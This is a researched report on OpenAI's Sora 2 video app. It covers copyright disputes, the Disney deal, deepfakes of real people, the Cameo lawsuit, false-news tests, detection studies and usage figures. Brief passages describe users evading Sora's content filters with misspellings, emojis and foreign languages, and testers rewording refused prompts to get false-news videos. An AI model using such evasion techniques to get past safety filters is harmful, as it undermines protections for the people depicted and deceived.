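In Japan the dispute quickly reached the government. Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawyer and member of parliament for the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, wrote on X that the widespread use of anime characters was a "serious issue under copyright law". He called an urgent online meeting with officials from the ministries involved. Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025) reports that the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI on 6 October to take measures against infringement, and that Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for intellectual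 property strategy, revealed the request four days later. Nintendo said, without naming OpenAI, that it would keep taking "necessary actions" against infringement, whether or not AI was involved.

The Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), a trade body that fights piracy of Japanese films, comics and games, wrote to OpenAI on 27 October. It asked OpenAI to stop training on CODA members' work without permission and to respond sincerely when members complained about Sora 2's videos (CODA, 2025). Two days later OpenAI let people in Japan use the app without an invitation.

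Japanese publishers added their objections on 31 October. Mateo's *18 Anime, Manga Companies Publish Joint Statement Criticizing Use of Generative AI* reports a statement from 18 companies, including Kodansha, Kadokawa and Square Enix. Essential Japan's *Japan’s top anime and manga publishers issue joint statement on Gen AI* describes a joint statement of the same date from 17 publishers and two associations, one of cartoonists and one of animation companies.

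Almost four weeks after Altman's post, CODA and the companies in Mateo's report were still objecting to an opt-out system. CODA said it was relying on media reports, which may have been out of date. But Altman's loose wording made it hard for anyone outside OpenAI to tell whether the opt-out rule still applied.

### The legal arguments

In the United States, copyright owners have the exclusive right to copy their work and to make new works based on it, and this can cover a distinctive character as well as a whole film. Copyright law does not generally treat an owner's silence as permission, so someone who wants to use the character normally asks first. Jason Bloom, a copyright lawyer, said an opt-out arrangement would be unusual for this reason, according to Haynes Boone's *Bloom in CNBC on OpenAI’s Copyright Gamble* (2025).

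On launch day, Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, said OpenAI was "certainly opening themselves up to lawsuits in particular cases", according to The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (2025). By 4 October, cartoon characters filled the feed, and Lemley told CNBC that "a lot of the videos" people made of such characters would infringe copyright and that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits" (*AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble*, 2025).

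Lemley also explained why owners would care even if they lost no sales. He said Taylor Swift would not want videos that showed her saying things she had never said, and he thought the owners of cartoon characters would feel the same. A company that has spent decades making a character suitable for children would not want it shown in a Nazi uniform.

The Economic Times reported Lemley's first warning alongside the case of Anthropic, another AI company, which had agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over training on pirated books. The settlement gives an idea of how expensive copyright claims can be, but it concerned the books used to train a model, while Lemley was warning about the characters a model produces.

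OpenAI's main legal defence was that training AI models on protected material was fair use, a US legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying, the amount copied and whether it harms the market for the original. Even if OpenAI was right about training, a finished clip of Pikachu could still infringe. Some clips might have had their own fair use defence, for example as parody, which may be why Lemley spoke of "a lot of" the videos rather than all of them.

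Altman defended the clips themselves on commercial more than legal grounds, arguing that "interactive fan fiction" would bring copyright owners a new and valuable kind of engagement. There was some precedent for that hope. Fortune (2025) compared the dispute with Napster's with the record labels and YouTube's with the television networks, and Scientific American also compared it with YouTube's early years, when infringement was common on the site.

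The comparison with YouTube is imperfect because YouTube's users upload existing videos, while OpenAI's model generated Sora's pictures and sound from a sentence the user supplied. US law can protect a website from damages over files its users upload if the site meets certain conditions, such as removing infringing material when the owner complains. OpenAI's role in producing the videos makes it harder for the company to present itself as a neutral host, and supports Rivkin's point that preventing infringement was OpenAI's own responsibility.

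Japanese law treats training a model separately from generating or distributing images, according to The Japan Times, so a company might be allowed to train on a cartoon and still infringe copyright by reproducing it. CODA argued that when a model's output closely resembles particular works, the copying done during training may itself be an infringement. It added that Japan generally requires permission beforehand and has no system that lets a company avoid liability by responding to objections afterwards.

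OpenAI's knowledge of the problem could also count against it in Japan. Panels at the country's Cultural Affairs Agency had said that AI platforms could be responsible if their products often infringed copyright. A company might breach the agency's guidance if it knew its model was likely to copy protected works and did nothing to restrict it. The filters OpenAI added after the first few days improved its position on this point.

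The attorney Sakon Kuramoto thought the clips could infringe copyright but did not expect many lawsuits, because suing OpenAI would be slow and expensive. He told The Japan Times that many copyright owners would conclude that "opting out is faster than filing a lawsuit".

### What Disney and OpenAI agreed

On 11 December 2025, about two months after Reuters reported that it had opted out, Disney announced that it would become Sora's "first major content licensing partner". For three years, users would be able to make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and *Star Wars*, along with their costumes, props, vehicles and settings. The same characters would be available in ChatGPT's image generator. The companies expected to start in early 2026.

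The licence excluded actors' faces and voices. It covered "animated, masked and creature characters", such as Darth Vader, who wears a mask, and Groot, a walking tree. Han Solo and Captain America were included only in animated or illustrated versions. The *Toy Story* characters could appear, but without their actors' voices. Disney could therefore license its own property without reopening the agencies' dispute over their clients' likenesses.

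Disney+ would stream a selection of the fan-made videos. Disney would also use OpenAI's API to build new products and give ChatGPT to its employees. Both companies promised controls against illegal or harmful clips, and OpenAI committed to age-appropriate policies.

Disney planned to buy $1 billion of OpenAI's shares and would also receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later on agreed terms. At the $500 billion valuation that Bloomberg Law had reported in October, $1 billion would have bought about 0.2% of OpenAI. Lichtenberg (2025), in *We’re not just going to want to be fed AI slop*, called the deal a "$1 billion licensing agreement", which could suggest that OpenAI was paying Disney $1 billion for the characters.

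Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) later reported that the deal was "entirely in stock warrants rather than a cash licensing fee". Most likely, the warrants were OpenAI's payment for the characters, and the $1 billion in Disney's announcement was a separate investment by Disney. Warrants are worth more if the company's shares rise, so Disney would have been betting on OpenAI's growth instead of taking a guaranteed fee.

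Disney's chief executive, Robert Iger, said the agreement would "thoughtfully and responsibly extend the reach of our storytelling" and give fans more personal ways to connect with its characters. Disney could already keep its characters out of Sora, but the agreement offered it a stake in a fast-growing company, new material for Disney+ and a say in how people used the characters.

The deal gave OpenAI a legal way to offer what users had been making without permission in October. It also brought in a large customer and gave Altman an answer to Hollywood's complaints. He said the agreement showed how AI companies and "creative leaders" could work together responsibly. Lichtenberg quoted an analyst at the investment firm Ark Invest who saw the deal as the dividing line between a "pre- and post-AI" era in entertainment.

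Disney said in its announcement that the deal still depended on the two companies negotiating definitive agreements and obtaining corporate and board approvals. It also warned investors that the deal might not go through.

### How the deal ended

On 24 March 2026, just over three months after the announcement, OpenAI said it was discontinuing Sora and that it and Disney were winding down their partnership. According to 404 Media, users had not yet been able to make anything with Disney's characters, so there were no fan videos to put on Disney+. The $1 billion investment did not go ahead.

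404 Media wrote that Disney had ended the partnership. Bloomberg, relying on OpenAI's statement, reported that the two companies were winding it down together, alongside OpenAI's decision to simplify its product range. Bloomberg's account fits the sequence of events better, because a partnership centred on Sora had little left to offer once OpenAI had decided to shut Sora down.

404 Media also took the collapse as a sign that "AI slop is indeed not the future of Hollywood." The collapse is weak evidence for that, because the deal ended before the public could try what it offered. Nobody found out whether Disney's fans wanted to make such videos or whether its subscribers would have watched them.

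## The case that the app spread deepfakes and low-quality video

Disney's licence covered masked and drawn characters but not actors' faces or voices. By then the use of real people had become a separate dispute, which critics well outside Hollywood had joined. They complained that users were putting people into videos without their consent, that the app could produce false footage viewers would take for real, and that it was filling social media with trivial clips, the "slop" that Altman himself had worried about. Fixing one of these problems does little for the others. For example, a clear label may stop viewers from believing a clip of a dead man shoplifting, but it does not spare his children from seeing it.

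*Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), an open letter to Altman from the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, touched on all three. J.B. Branch, who signed it, accused OpenAI of "a reckless disregard for product safety". He asked the company to withdraw Sora 2 from the app, the website and the API, but OpenAI kept the app running. Branch compared the feed to "sugary cereal for the brain". He granted that Sora's fun videos had some social value, but thought it small compared with the damage to visual evidence.

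### OpenAI's safeguards

On launch day, OpenAI published a System Card that named the nonconsensual use of likenesses and misleading videos as risks and described several layers of protection.

Real people were supposed to appear only with their consent, through cameos they had recorded themselves, and the model was supposed to refuse text requests for public figures. OpenAI also barred video uploads and restricted photos of realistic people, which blocked the easiest way to make a video of a neighbour or an ex-partner.

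The filters that checked each finished video included a "reasoning monitor", a separate AI model that OpenAI had trained to check a clip's pictures and speech against the company's content rules. OpenAI applied stricter limits to users it believed were under 18. Users could report clips, and software and human reviewers looked for patterns of misuse. OpenAI could remove material or penalize an account, and the account's owner could respond.

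OpenAI relied on the moving watermark and C2PA metadata, a standard digital record of a file's origin, to identify clips that left the app. Someone scrolling past a clip wouldn't see the metadata unless they checked for it. OpenAI also kept internal search tools that could trace a picture or sound back to Sora.

To test the filters, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from people trying to get forbidden material out of the model. It ran the prompts through a version of Sora 2 that would not refuse them, then measured how well its safety software classified the results.

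| Type of content | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Nudity or sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Political persuasion that broke the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

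By these figures, about 49 of every 1,000 violent clips would get past the output check, compared with 3 of every 1,000 clips about self-harm. The stricter self-harm filter also blocked 5.4% of harmless clips. The real failure rate could be lower, since the prompt filter would stop some requests earlier, or higher, because users kept inventing new ways around the filters. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* describes comments in which Sora users recommended misspellings, emojis and foreign languages to one another for this purpose.

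The bigger gap is that none of the six categories OpenAI measured covers fake news reports or clips that humiliate a real person without being sexual, violent or hateful. These two kinds of video caused most of the trouble.

### Martin Luther King Jr. and other dead public figures

Despite the ban on public figures, users made clips of dead ones, including Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X and Kurt Cobain, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). Fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. showed him stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from the police and acting out racial stereotypes. Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her videos of her father, and King's daughter Bernice agreed, writing "Please stop."

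King's estate complained, and on 16 October 2025 the estate and OpenAI announced that the app would block videos of him while OpenAI strengthened its rules for historical figures. Operation HOPE, a nonprofit that described itself as a "bridge" between the two sides, helped them. Altman co-chaired its AI ethics council, a connection few grieving families would have.

OpenAI saw "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but accepted that families should have the final say. Bernice King wrote that many of the clips "never rose to the level of free speech" and called them "foolishness". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, also reported her point that many states let heirs control a dead person's likeness, some for up to 100 years. California's term is 70 years.

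*Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, a law journal article, points out that the First Amendment applies to government action. It might limit a law against deepfakes, but it did not require a private company to produce them.

Under the new policy, an estate could ask OpenAI to stop using a dead person's likeness. This opt-out rule resembled the one that had angered the studios over copyrighted characters, and it left families to make the request. The likenesses of other famous dead people stayed available after the King decision. OpenAI later restricted clips of Michael Jackson and Fred Rogers, the children's television host, but, as Fortune (2025) noted, only after an outcry from estates and the actors' union.

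### Bryan Cranston and living performers

From the start, the app required living people to opt in before users could generate their likeness, but the rule did not always work. In the first weeks, some users generated the voice and face of *Breaking Bad* star Bryan Cranston without his consent. Cranston raised the issue with SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October he, the union, OpenAI and the main talent bodies issued a joint statement about voices and likenesses.

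In the statement SAG-AFTRA (2025) published, OpenAI expressed regret for "these unintentional generations", said it had strengthened its filters, and promised to act quickly on complaints. Cranston said he had been "deeply concerned not just for myself, but for all performers", and thanked OpenAI for the changes. The case ended with better enforcement of a rule OpenAI already had, but the statement included no test of how much enforcement had improved. Sean Astin, the union's president, wanted the protection written into law, and all the parties backed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against unauthorized digital replicas.

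Some performers had concerns beyond whether they had given permission. The actress Chaley Rose told NPR that the technology was "kind of cool" and "kind of scary", and that she would hate to lose control over the performance itself. Others were happy to take part, including the boxer and influencer Jake Paul, who let people use his likeness and reportedly reposted a fake clip of himself having a meltdown in a Starbucks.

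An ordinary user who let everyone use their cameo, expecting jokes, could find their likeness in a stranger's sexual fantasy. Public Citizen, citing Business Insider, described fetish videos of real women who had recorded cameos. The clips contained no nudity, which may be why filters designed to catch nudity missed them. The women could delete the clips and withdraw permission, but by then someone had already made the videos and might have downloaded copies.

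OpenAI later added a setting that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to a person's appearance, but it loosened other rules. By 23 March 2026, it was letting people make videos from photos of family and friends if they declared that everyone in the picture had agreed. The people in the photo no longer had to do anything themselves, so OpenAI relied on the uploader's declaration. It applied stricter filters to these clips than to cameos and put a watermark on any that users shared.

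### The lawsuit over the name "cameo"

The word "cameo" also led to a lawsuit. Cameo, a company that sells personalized video messages from celebrities, sued OpenAI for trademark infringement after the launch. It had reason to worry, since its customers pay for real messages from celebrities and OpenAI was using the same name for fake ones.

On 21 November 2025, California federal judge Eumi K. Lee ordered OpenAI to stop using the name "Cameo" for a Sora feature until 22 December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporarily Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ in Sora IP Lawsuit* (2025). OpenAI renamed the feature "characters". Lee extended the order in December and, on 14 February 2026, replaced it with a preliminary injunction, which lasts while a case proceeds. She found that the company Cameo was likely to win and that OpenAI was using "a nearly identical marketing strategy", according to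 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026).

OpenAI argued that "cameo" only described what the feature did. Trademark law gives weak protection to words that only describe a product, and stronger protection to words that hint at it. Lee put "cameo" in the stronger group, according to Particle.news' *Judge Blocks OpenAI From Using 'Cameo' for Sora Video Feature*. A spokesperson told Engadget that OpenAI disagreed that anyone could "claim exclusive ownership over the word". OpenAI gave notice of an appeal on 11 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Taking Trademark Suit ‘Cameo’ Label Ban to Ninth Circuit* (2026). The injunction covered only the name, so the feature could continue.

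### Tests with false news

The best-known test of whether Sora 2 would produce false news came from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, describe how two analysts took the 20 most recent false claims in NewsGuard's database, leaving out six about named public officials because Sora was supposed to refuse those. The analysts typed each claim into the app as a plain statement and, if the app refused, reworded the request up to twice.

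The app made videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. Most looked like television news, with a presenter reading out the false claim. One showed a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing that the company was dropping its Super Bowl sponsorship because of the half-time performer (Coca-Cola was not a sponsor). The app made videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations, including some of election officials in Moldova tearing up ballots.

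The app refused four claims, two of them about medicine. It also blocked requests that named Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The phrase "Ukraine's wartime chief" produced a lookalike on 10 October but failed five days later, which suggests OpenAI was closing such gaps as it found them. The safeguards were real, though a person could often get around them in a few minutes, so Public Citizen went too far in calling them "non-existent in practice". Misinformation researchers similarly told the Guardian the safeguards were effectively "not real" after generating videos of mass shootings and bomb scares, according to RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025).

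NewsGuard's sample of 20 claims was small, and it did not run the same claims through rival models, so the 80% figure does not show that Sora was worse than they were. The test also did not show whether people would believe the videos. Outside the test, NewsGuard found three Sora clips, supposedly of police detaining and pepper-spraying antifa protesters, that drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok. Many people seemed to believe the clips even though they still had their watermarks. Free online tools could also remove the watermark.

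Viewers who asked a chatbot whether a Sora video was real would usually have got a wrong answer. NewsGuard later made 20 more Sora videos of false claims and showed them, without watermarks, to three chatbots. The Decoder reported that Grok failed to recognize them as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had tools that could trace Sora videos but kept them for internal use.

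### Whether viewers could tell

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could tell AI video from real video. In November 2025 they showed 973 American adults 18 short clips each of everyday scenes related to health, the environment and entertainment. Half the clips were real, and half came from Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants averaged 62.5%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognized 61.5% of the AI clips, so nearly four in ten passed as real.

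Participants also overestimated their own skill, ranking themselves about 13 percentile points too high on average. The weakest quarter expected to get 59% right but got 45%. Overconfident participants also tended to say they were more willing to share clips they thought were real. This is a correlation and doesn't cover what they actually shared, but it fits the way the pepper-spray videos spread.

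The test conditions could have made fakes easier or harder to spot than in real life. The researchers removed the sound, which was one of Sora 2's main selling points and could have made its videos either more convincing or easier to identify as fake. They also told people to look for fakes, and someone scrolling through a feed is probably less alert. The overall scores combine results for all three generators, so they don't measure Sora 2 alone.

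In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 viewers averaged a similar 60%, but they recognized only 43% of clips generated from text. The researchers made their clips in ComfyUI, a separate program for running video models, so the result is only indirect evidence about Sora.

Even inside the Sora app, where every clip was AI-generated, some people mistook clips for real footage. "Genuinely forgot I was watching Sora and thought this was real," one commenter wrote. Others joked that a clip was surely "fooling some Facebook moms". These comments don't show how common the mistake was. The study that collected them also found users telling one another off for misusing real people's images.

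Software did better on the narrower problem of detecting fakes of specific real people. *ExposeAnyone* (2026) tested detectors on Sora 2 clips of three well-known people with cameos: Altman, the investor Mark Cuban and the YouTuber known as iJustine. Existing deepfake detectors failed, but the paper's new method, which learns how a particular person's face moves when they speak, scored an average AUC of 94.44%. AUC is the chance that a detector will rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 50% is no better than guessing. The method suits famous people because there is plenty of genuine footage to learn from, but it would not help with an invented newsreader, for whom no such footage exists.

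Researchers disagreed about how much harm this would do. Daisy Soderberg-Rivkin, a former trust and safety manager at TikTok, worried less about one fake swinging an election than about "a baseline erosion of trust". In NPR's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal.'* (2025), disinformation experts also warned of the "liar's dividend", in which a politician caught on camera can dismiss the real video as fake because convincing fakes are common. Deepfakes had caused a panic before, but "society hasn't really decayed because of deepfakes," Messing, a researcher, told GBH (2025), noting that few of the earlier ones had gained traction. Messing allowed that Sora might be different because it made deepfakes so easy to create.

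### The complaint about slop

The objection to slop applies even when it fools no one. Jose Marichal, a political scientist at California Lutheran University, found his feeds full of clips such as a house cat riding a wild animal past a doorbell camera. He did not blame people for watching, but he worried about what happens when such clips dominate, as he explained in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’* (O'Brien, 2025). He said people need information that is "mostly true" to govern themselves, and that without it they become either sceptical of everything or certain of whatever they already think.

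The writer Cal Newport objected more to the app's effect on its users. He wrote in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* that it takes the engagement that drives TikTok and "removes any last vestiges of human agency". This is hard to reconcile with the fans who spent hours making clips. Newport was also wrong to describe the app as a way of selling advertisements, since it carried none. Zelda Williams called the clips of her father "horrible slop" and accused their makers of turning human lives into "disgusting, over-processed hotdogs".

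After the app launched, two OpenAI researchers publicly shared doubts about it. John Hallman, who worked on training the company's models, wrote on X that "AI-based feeds are scary." Hallman acknowledged feeling "some concern" on first learning of the planned release, but thought the team had done the best job it could, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI staff grapples with the company’s social media push*. Boaz Barak felt a "mix of worry and excitement" and thought it "premature to congratulate ourselves" on avoiding the pitfalls of deepfakes and other social apps. *I’ve fallen into Sora’s slippery slop* quotes Barak adding that there is a limit to what anyone can know before people use a product.

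This complaint has the least evidence of the three. A researcher can count how many false claims an app will illustrate, but "slop" is partly a matter of taste, and Siegler had found the same clips very funny. Nobody measured how much of the video on TikTok or Instagram came from Sora, or what people would have watched instead.

### OpenAI's replies and the effects after the closure

OpenAI usually answered that misuse broke its rules and that it was improving its filters. "We take action when we detect misuse," its spokesperson Niko Felix told NewsGuard, pointing to the watermarks, the metadata and the extra checks on cameos. A former OpenAI engineer defended the release to NPR, arguing that people already couldn't tell what was real online. "If OpenAI didn't release Sora, someone else would have," the engineer said. But another former employee feared that companies would bend their rules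 to keep up with one another.

OpenAI was still promising to strengthen the safeguards on 23 March 2026, the day before it announced that it was closing the app. Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that campaigns against deceptive AI, did not regret the closure, but he was angry that companies seemed to change course for business reasons and not because of the harm. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (Field, 2026) quotes him as saying that in six months OpenAI had "normalized" a world where people are unsure what they are looking at, whether it is a joke or footage of the war in Iran, and that the consequences "will reverberate even if the app is gone."

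It is hard to say how much of that uncertainty Sora caused, because Veo 3 came before it and other models soon followed. But Gregory was right that closing one app would not end the uncertainty. In August 2026, four months after the Sora app shut down, Liang, Ma and colleagues published *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, a study in which reviewers judged clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. The reviewers recognized only 40.7% of the fakes from Seedance 2.0, the ByteDance model that had by then replaced Sora in discussions of the end of Hollywood.

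## How many people used it, and for how long

Millions of people installed the Sora app, but monthly downloads fell by more than 60% between November 2025 and January 2026. Most people who tried the app soon stopped opening it, though both its admirers and its critics had expected them to keep using it. The number who stayed is much less certain. Estimates of daily users range from under 500,000 to 3 million, and one widely repeated retention figure implies far fewer than even the lowest estimate.

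### The launch

Bill Peebles announced on X that people had downloaded the app more than a million times in under five days. The app reached a million faster than ChatGPT had, according to the BBC's *OpenAI video app Sora hits 1 million downloads faster than ChatGPT*, even though Sora was still invitation-only.

Appfigures, a firm that tracks app downloads and spending, estimated that Sora was installed 56,000 times on its first day and 108,000 times on its second, 9to5Mac reported. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each had about 80,000 installs on their first day. For the first week, Appfigures estimated 627,000 downloads for Sora and 606,000 for ChatGPT's iPhone app, which came out in May 2023. But ChatGPT's app launched only in the United States, and Storyboard18 noted that about 45,000 of Sora's downloads came from Canada. Counting only American downloads, Sora had 96% as many as ChatGPT.

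Appfigures' estimate of 627,000 downloads in seven days conflicts with OpenAI's figure of a million in under five. OpenAI's figure is probably more accurate, because the company could count its own downloads and Appfigures later raised its estimates. By early November, Appfigures had raised its estimate of first-day downloads from 56,000 to about 110,000, according to Digital Watch's *Appfigures revises iOS estimates as Sora’s launch on Android launch leaps ahead*. If its weekly estimate was too low by the same proportion, the true total was about 1.2 million, which would be consistent with OpenAI's figure.

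Sora was third in the US App Store on launch day and first within three or four days. EMARKETER's *Sora’s rise hints at future where AI content fuels the social feed* reported that it had overtaken ChatGPT and Gemini. Sora spent 20 days at the top, according to *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a ranking by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. But some early downloads came from people without an invitation code, who could not yet use the app.

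The Android version started faster than the iPhone version. Appfigures estimated 470,000 Android installs on the first day, 296,000 of them in the US, compared with a revised estimate of 69,300 US installs on the iPhone version's first day. The comparison favours Android, because by the Android launch OpenAI had dropped the invitation requirement in its main markets and the app was available in seven countries instead of two. Still, many people wanted to try Sora five weeks after its release.

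### Downloads after the launch

Appfigures' monthly estimates cover iPhone and Android. The figures up to January come from Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*, and the February figure comes from RCTV's *Sora Is Gone. Here's What the Numbers Actually Mean* (2026), which does not say who estimated it.

| Month | Downloads worldwide | Change from the month before |
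|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (one day) | 0.5 million | – |
| October 2025 | 2.5 million | – |
| November 2025 | 3.2 million | +28% |
| December 2025 | 2.2 million | −31% |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million | −45% |
| February 2026 | 1.1 million | −6% to −8% |

The September figure looks wrong. The app was out for only one day that month, and even Appfigures' revised estimate for that day was 110,000. Some of October's downloads may have ended up in September's total, which would not affect the sum of the two months.

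Total downloads rose in November only because Android users could now join. Downloads on iPhones fell by about 30% that month. In the Sherwood News article *OpenAI’s Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*, Broderick and Bumas, who also used Appfigures' data, reported nearly 2.7 million iPhone downloads up to the end of October, 1.9 million in November and 1.5 million in December.

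Downloads fell about 63% from their November peak to January. News reports often quoted only the 45% fall in January alone and left out the earlier fall. Axios, for example, wrote that downloads had plunged 45% by January, which a reader could take as the whole decline since the launch.

The two accounts of Appfigures' data disagree about December downloads. Broderick and Bumas, in Sherwood, gave 1.5 million on iPhones and 1.7 million on Android, or 3.2 million in all, while Neowin gave 2.2 million. Neither total looks like a misprint, since the Sherwood figures add up and Neowin's total fits the 32% fall it reported for that month. The most likely explanation is that Appfigures revised its estimates between the two articles, as it had done for launch day, but neither article mentions a revision.

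Estimates from Sensor Tower, another market research firm, slightly support the lower figure. *After the Wave* (Xin, Zhang and Liang, 2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, reports that Sensor Tower counted more than 8 million downloads in the last three months of 2025. Neowin's figures for October to December add up to 7.9 million, whereas Sherwood's add up to about 9.2 million, including launch day. The dispute affects the timing of the decline more than its size. If the app had 3.2 million downloads in December, downloads fell 63% in January instead of 45%.

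According to Sensor Tower, weekly downloads fell 76%, from a peak of 1.39 million in mid-November to 326,800 in the last week of 2025. At that final weekly rate, the app would have gained about 1.4 million downloads in a month, close to Appfigures' estimate for January.

Two figures from Andreessen Horowitz are much higher. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025), published on 18 December, gives a total of over 12 million without naming a source. Appfigures' total did not approach 10 million until the end of January. *Andreessen Horowitz's Olivia Moore on top 100 consumer AI apps* (TBPN Digest, 2026), a summary of an interview, gives a peak of roughly 6 million downloads a month. Downloads would have reached about that number if the pace of Sensor Tower's best week had lasted a month, but it did not.

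The app also fell in the store rankings. In early 2026, the blogger Spencer Dailey wrote in *OpenAI’s Sora now sits at #71 in the US App Store* that it was moving between 70th and 80th among free iPhone apps in the US and was 108th in Google's store. It was eighth in the photo and video category, behind Meta's Vibes. Neowin reported that it had left the American top 100. Ben Thompson, who had come to like the app in October, acknowledged the dip. Dailey quotes him as writing that AI would "never be human, which is what humans want most of all."

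For comparison, people downloaded TikTok more than 18 million times in December and YouTube 5 million times. Downloads understate how much more popular those apps are than Sora, because most people who want them already have them. In the US, Sora's biggest market, its daily downloads fell below TikTok's within a week of the Android launch.

### Sora clips on other platforms

Download counts leave out people who watched Sora clips only on other platforms. Watermarked clips on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube gave Sora free publicity, but the views went to its rivals. Broderick and Bumas treated these reposts as the main evidence of how popular the clips were, because the Sora app did not publish totals for views or likes.

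They found that interest was brief. The Instagram account @bestsoravids and the YouTube channel Epic Rankz had drawn millions of views by reposting clips, but their most successful posts all came in the first week or two after the launch. @bestsoravids stopped uploading after a few weeks. In the first half of December, only 20 YouTube videos with the hashtag #sora or #sora2 reached a million views.

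That count is a low estimate, since many people reposted clips without a hashtag and some removed the watermark. Sources also disagree somewhat about when the burst ended. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, describes Sora videos "all over social media" towards the end of 2025, mainly of cats ringing doorbells and people arguing in restaurants, before the novelty wore off. Reposts can circulate for weeks after the accounts that collected them have stopped, so both descriptions could be right.

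People were still interested in AI video. Broderick and Bumas had found that four of the ten YouTube channels with the most subscribers in the summer of 2025, before Sora 2 existed, consisted entirely of AI-generated videos. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) argues that people watched AI clips on Instagram and TikTok, which had about 3 billion and 2 billion monthly users, and that the clips went viral there too. Viewers could enjoy Sora's videos every day without installing the app, and creators had good reason to post on those platforms because the audience was there.

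### Daily and monthly users

The firms that tracked Sora estimated how many people used it. Sensor Tower uses its own data and data from developers, and covers only Apple's and Google's stores, according to *State of Mobile 2026 report shows AI chatbot search and assistant growth*. Similarweb, which estimates traffic to websites and apps, covered iPhone and Android users worldwide, according to AIgazine's *OpenAI Sora daily users hit 1M peak then settle at 750K*. Counts of mobile users leave out anyone who used Sora only through its website.

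| Estimate | Period | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | Early November 2025 | Similarweb | Daily users of the phone app |
| About 750,000 | Mid-November to early December 2025 | Similarweb | Daily users of the phone app |
| About 1 million, then under 500,000 | Soon after the launch, then later | The Wall Street Journal | Daily users |
| Over 3 million | Reported on 9 March 2026 | Sensor Tower, through Moore | Daily users of the phone app |
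| 4.7 million | March 2026 | Sensor Tower, through Bloomberg | Monthly users of the phone app |

Similarweb and the Journal agree that the app peaked at about a million users but differ on what followed. Similarweb's estimate settled in the mid-700,000s for several weeks. In the Journal's account, as retold in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, the number quickly dropped to around 500,000 and never recovered. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* puts the later number at less than half the peak. The Similarweb and Journal accounts would be consistent if the number kept falling after early December, when new downloads were dwindling.

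By contrast, Moore, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote two weeks before the closure announcement that Sensor Tower still counted more than 3 million daily users, and included a chart whose title described the number as still climbing. Moore agreed that Sora had stopped spreading as a social app, and that falling downloads had kept it off the firm's list of the top 50 mobile AI products. Moore attributed the continued use to video creators, who kept using the model even when they posted the results elsewhere.

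Sora's daily use could have risen while its downloads fell, but only if the app kept an unusually large share of its users. An app that gains a million people a month and keeps most of them will grow, even if it used to gain three million.

Sensor Tower's own monthly figures make this hard to believe. The monthly total counts each person once, however often they open the app. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) reported 4.7 million monthly users, so 3 million daily users would be 64% of the monthly total, and the average user would have opened Sora on about 20 days out of 31. Moore and Moore gives estimates from Yipit, another data firm, that put the share at 36% for ChatGPT and 21% for Gemini. The same article gives Sensor Tower's figures for two other AI apps in mid-December, which work out to 25% for Grok and 16% for Meta AI, the app that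 contained Vibes.

If Sora's users had opened the app as often as Grok's or Meta AI's users opened theirs, 4.7 million monthly users would have meant about 750,000 to 1.2 million on a typical day. The Journal's figure of 500,000 daily users implies that the average monthly user opened Sora on about three days a month, which seems reasonable for a tool people used when they had an idea for a video.

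Figures for Kling, a rival video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, also cast doubt on the 3 million. Kling had 7.8 million monthly users in March and an average of 2.6 million weekly users in the last week of the month. If Moore's figure is right, Sora had more users in a day than Kling had in a week, despite having far fewer in a month. Sensor Tower's daily and monthly estimates may cover different periods or come from different models, but the 3 million should not count as evidence that Sora was growing unless something else supports it.

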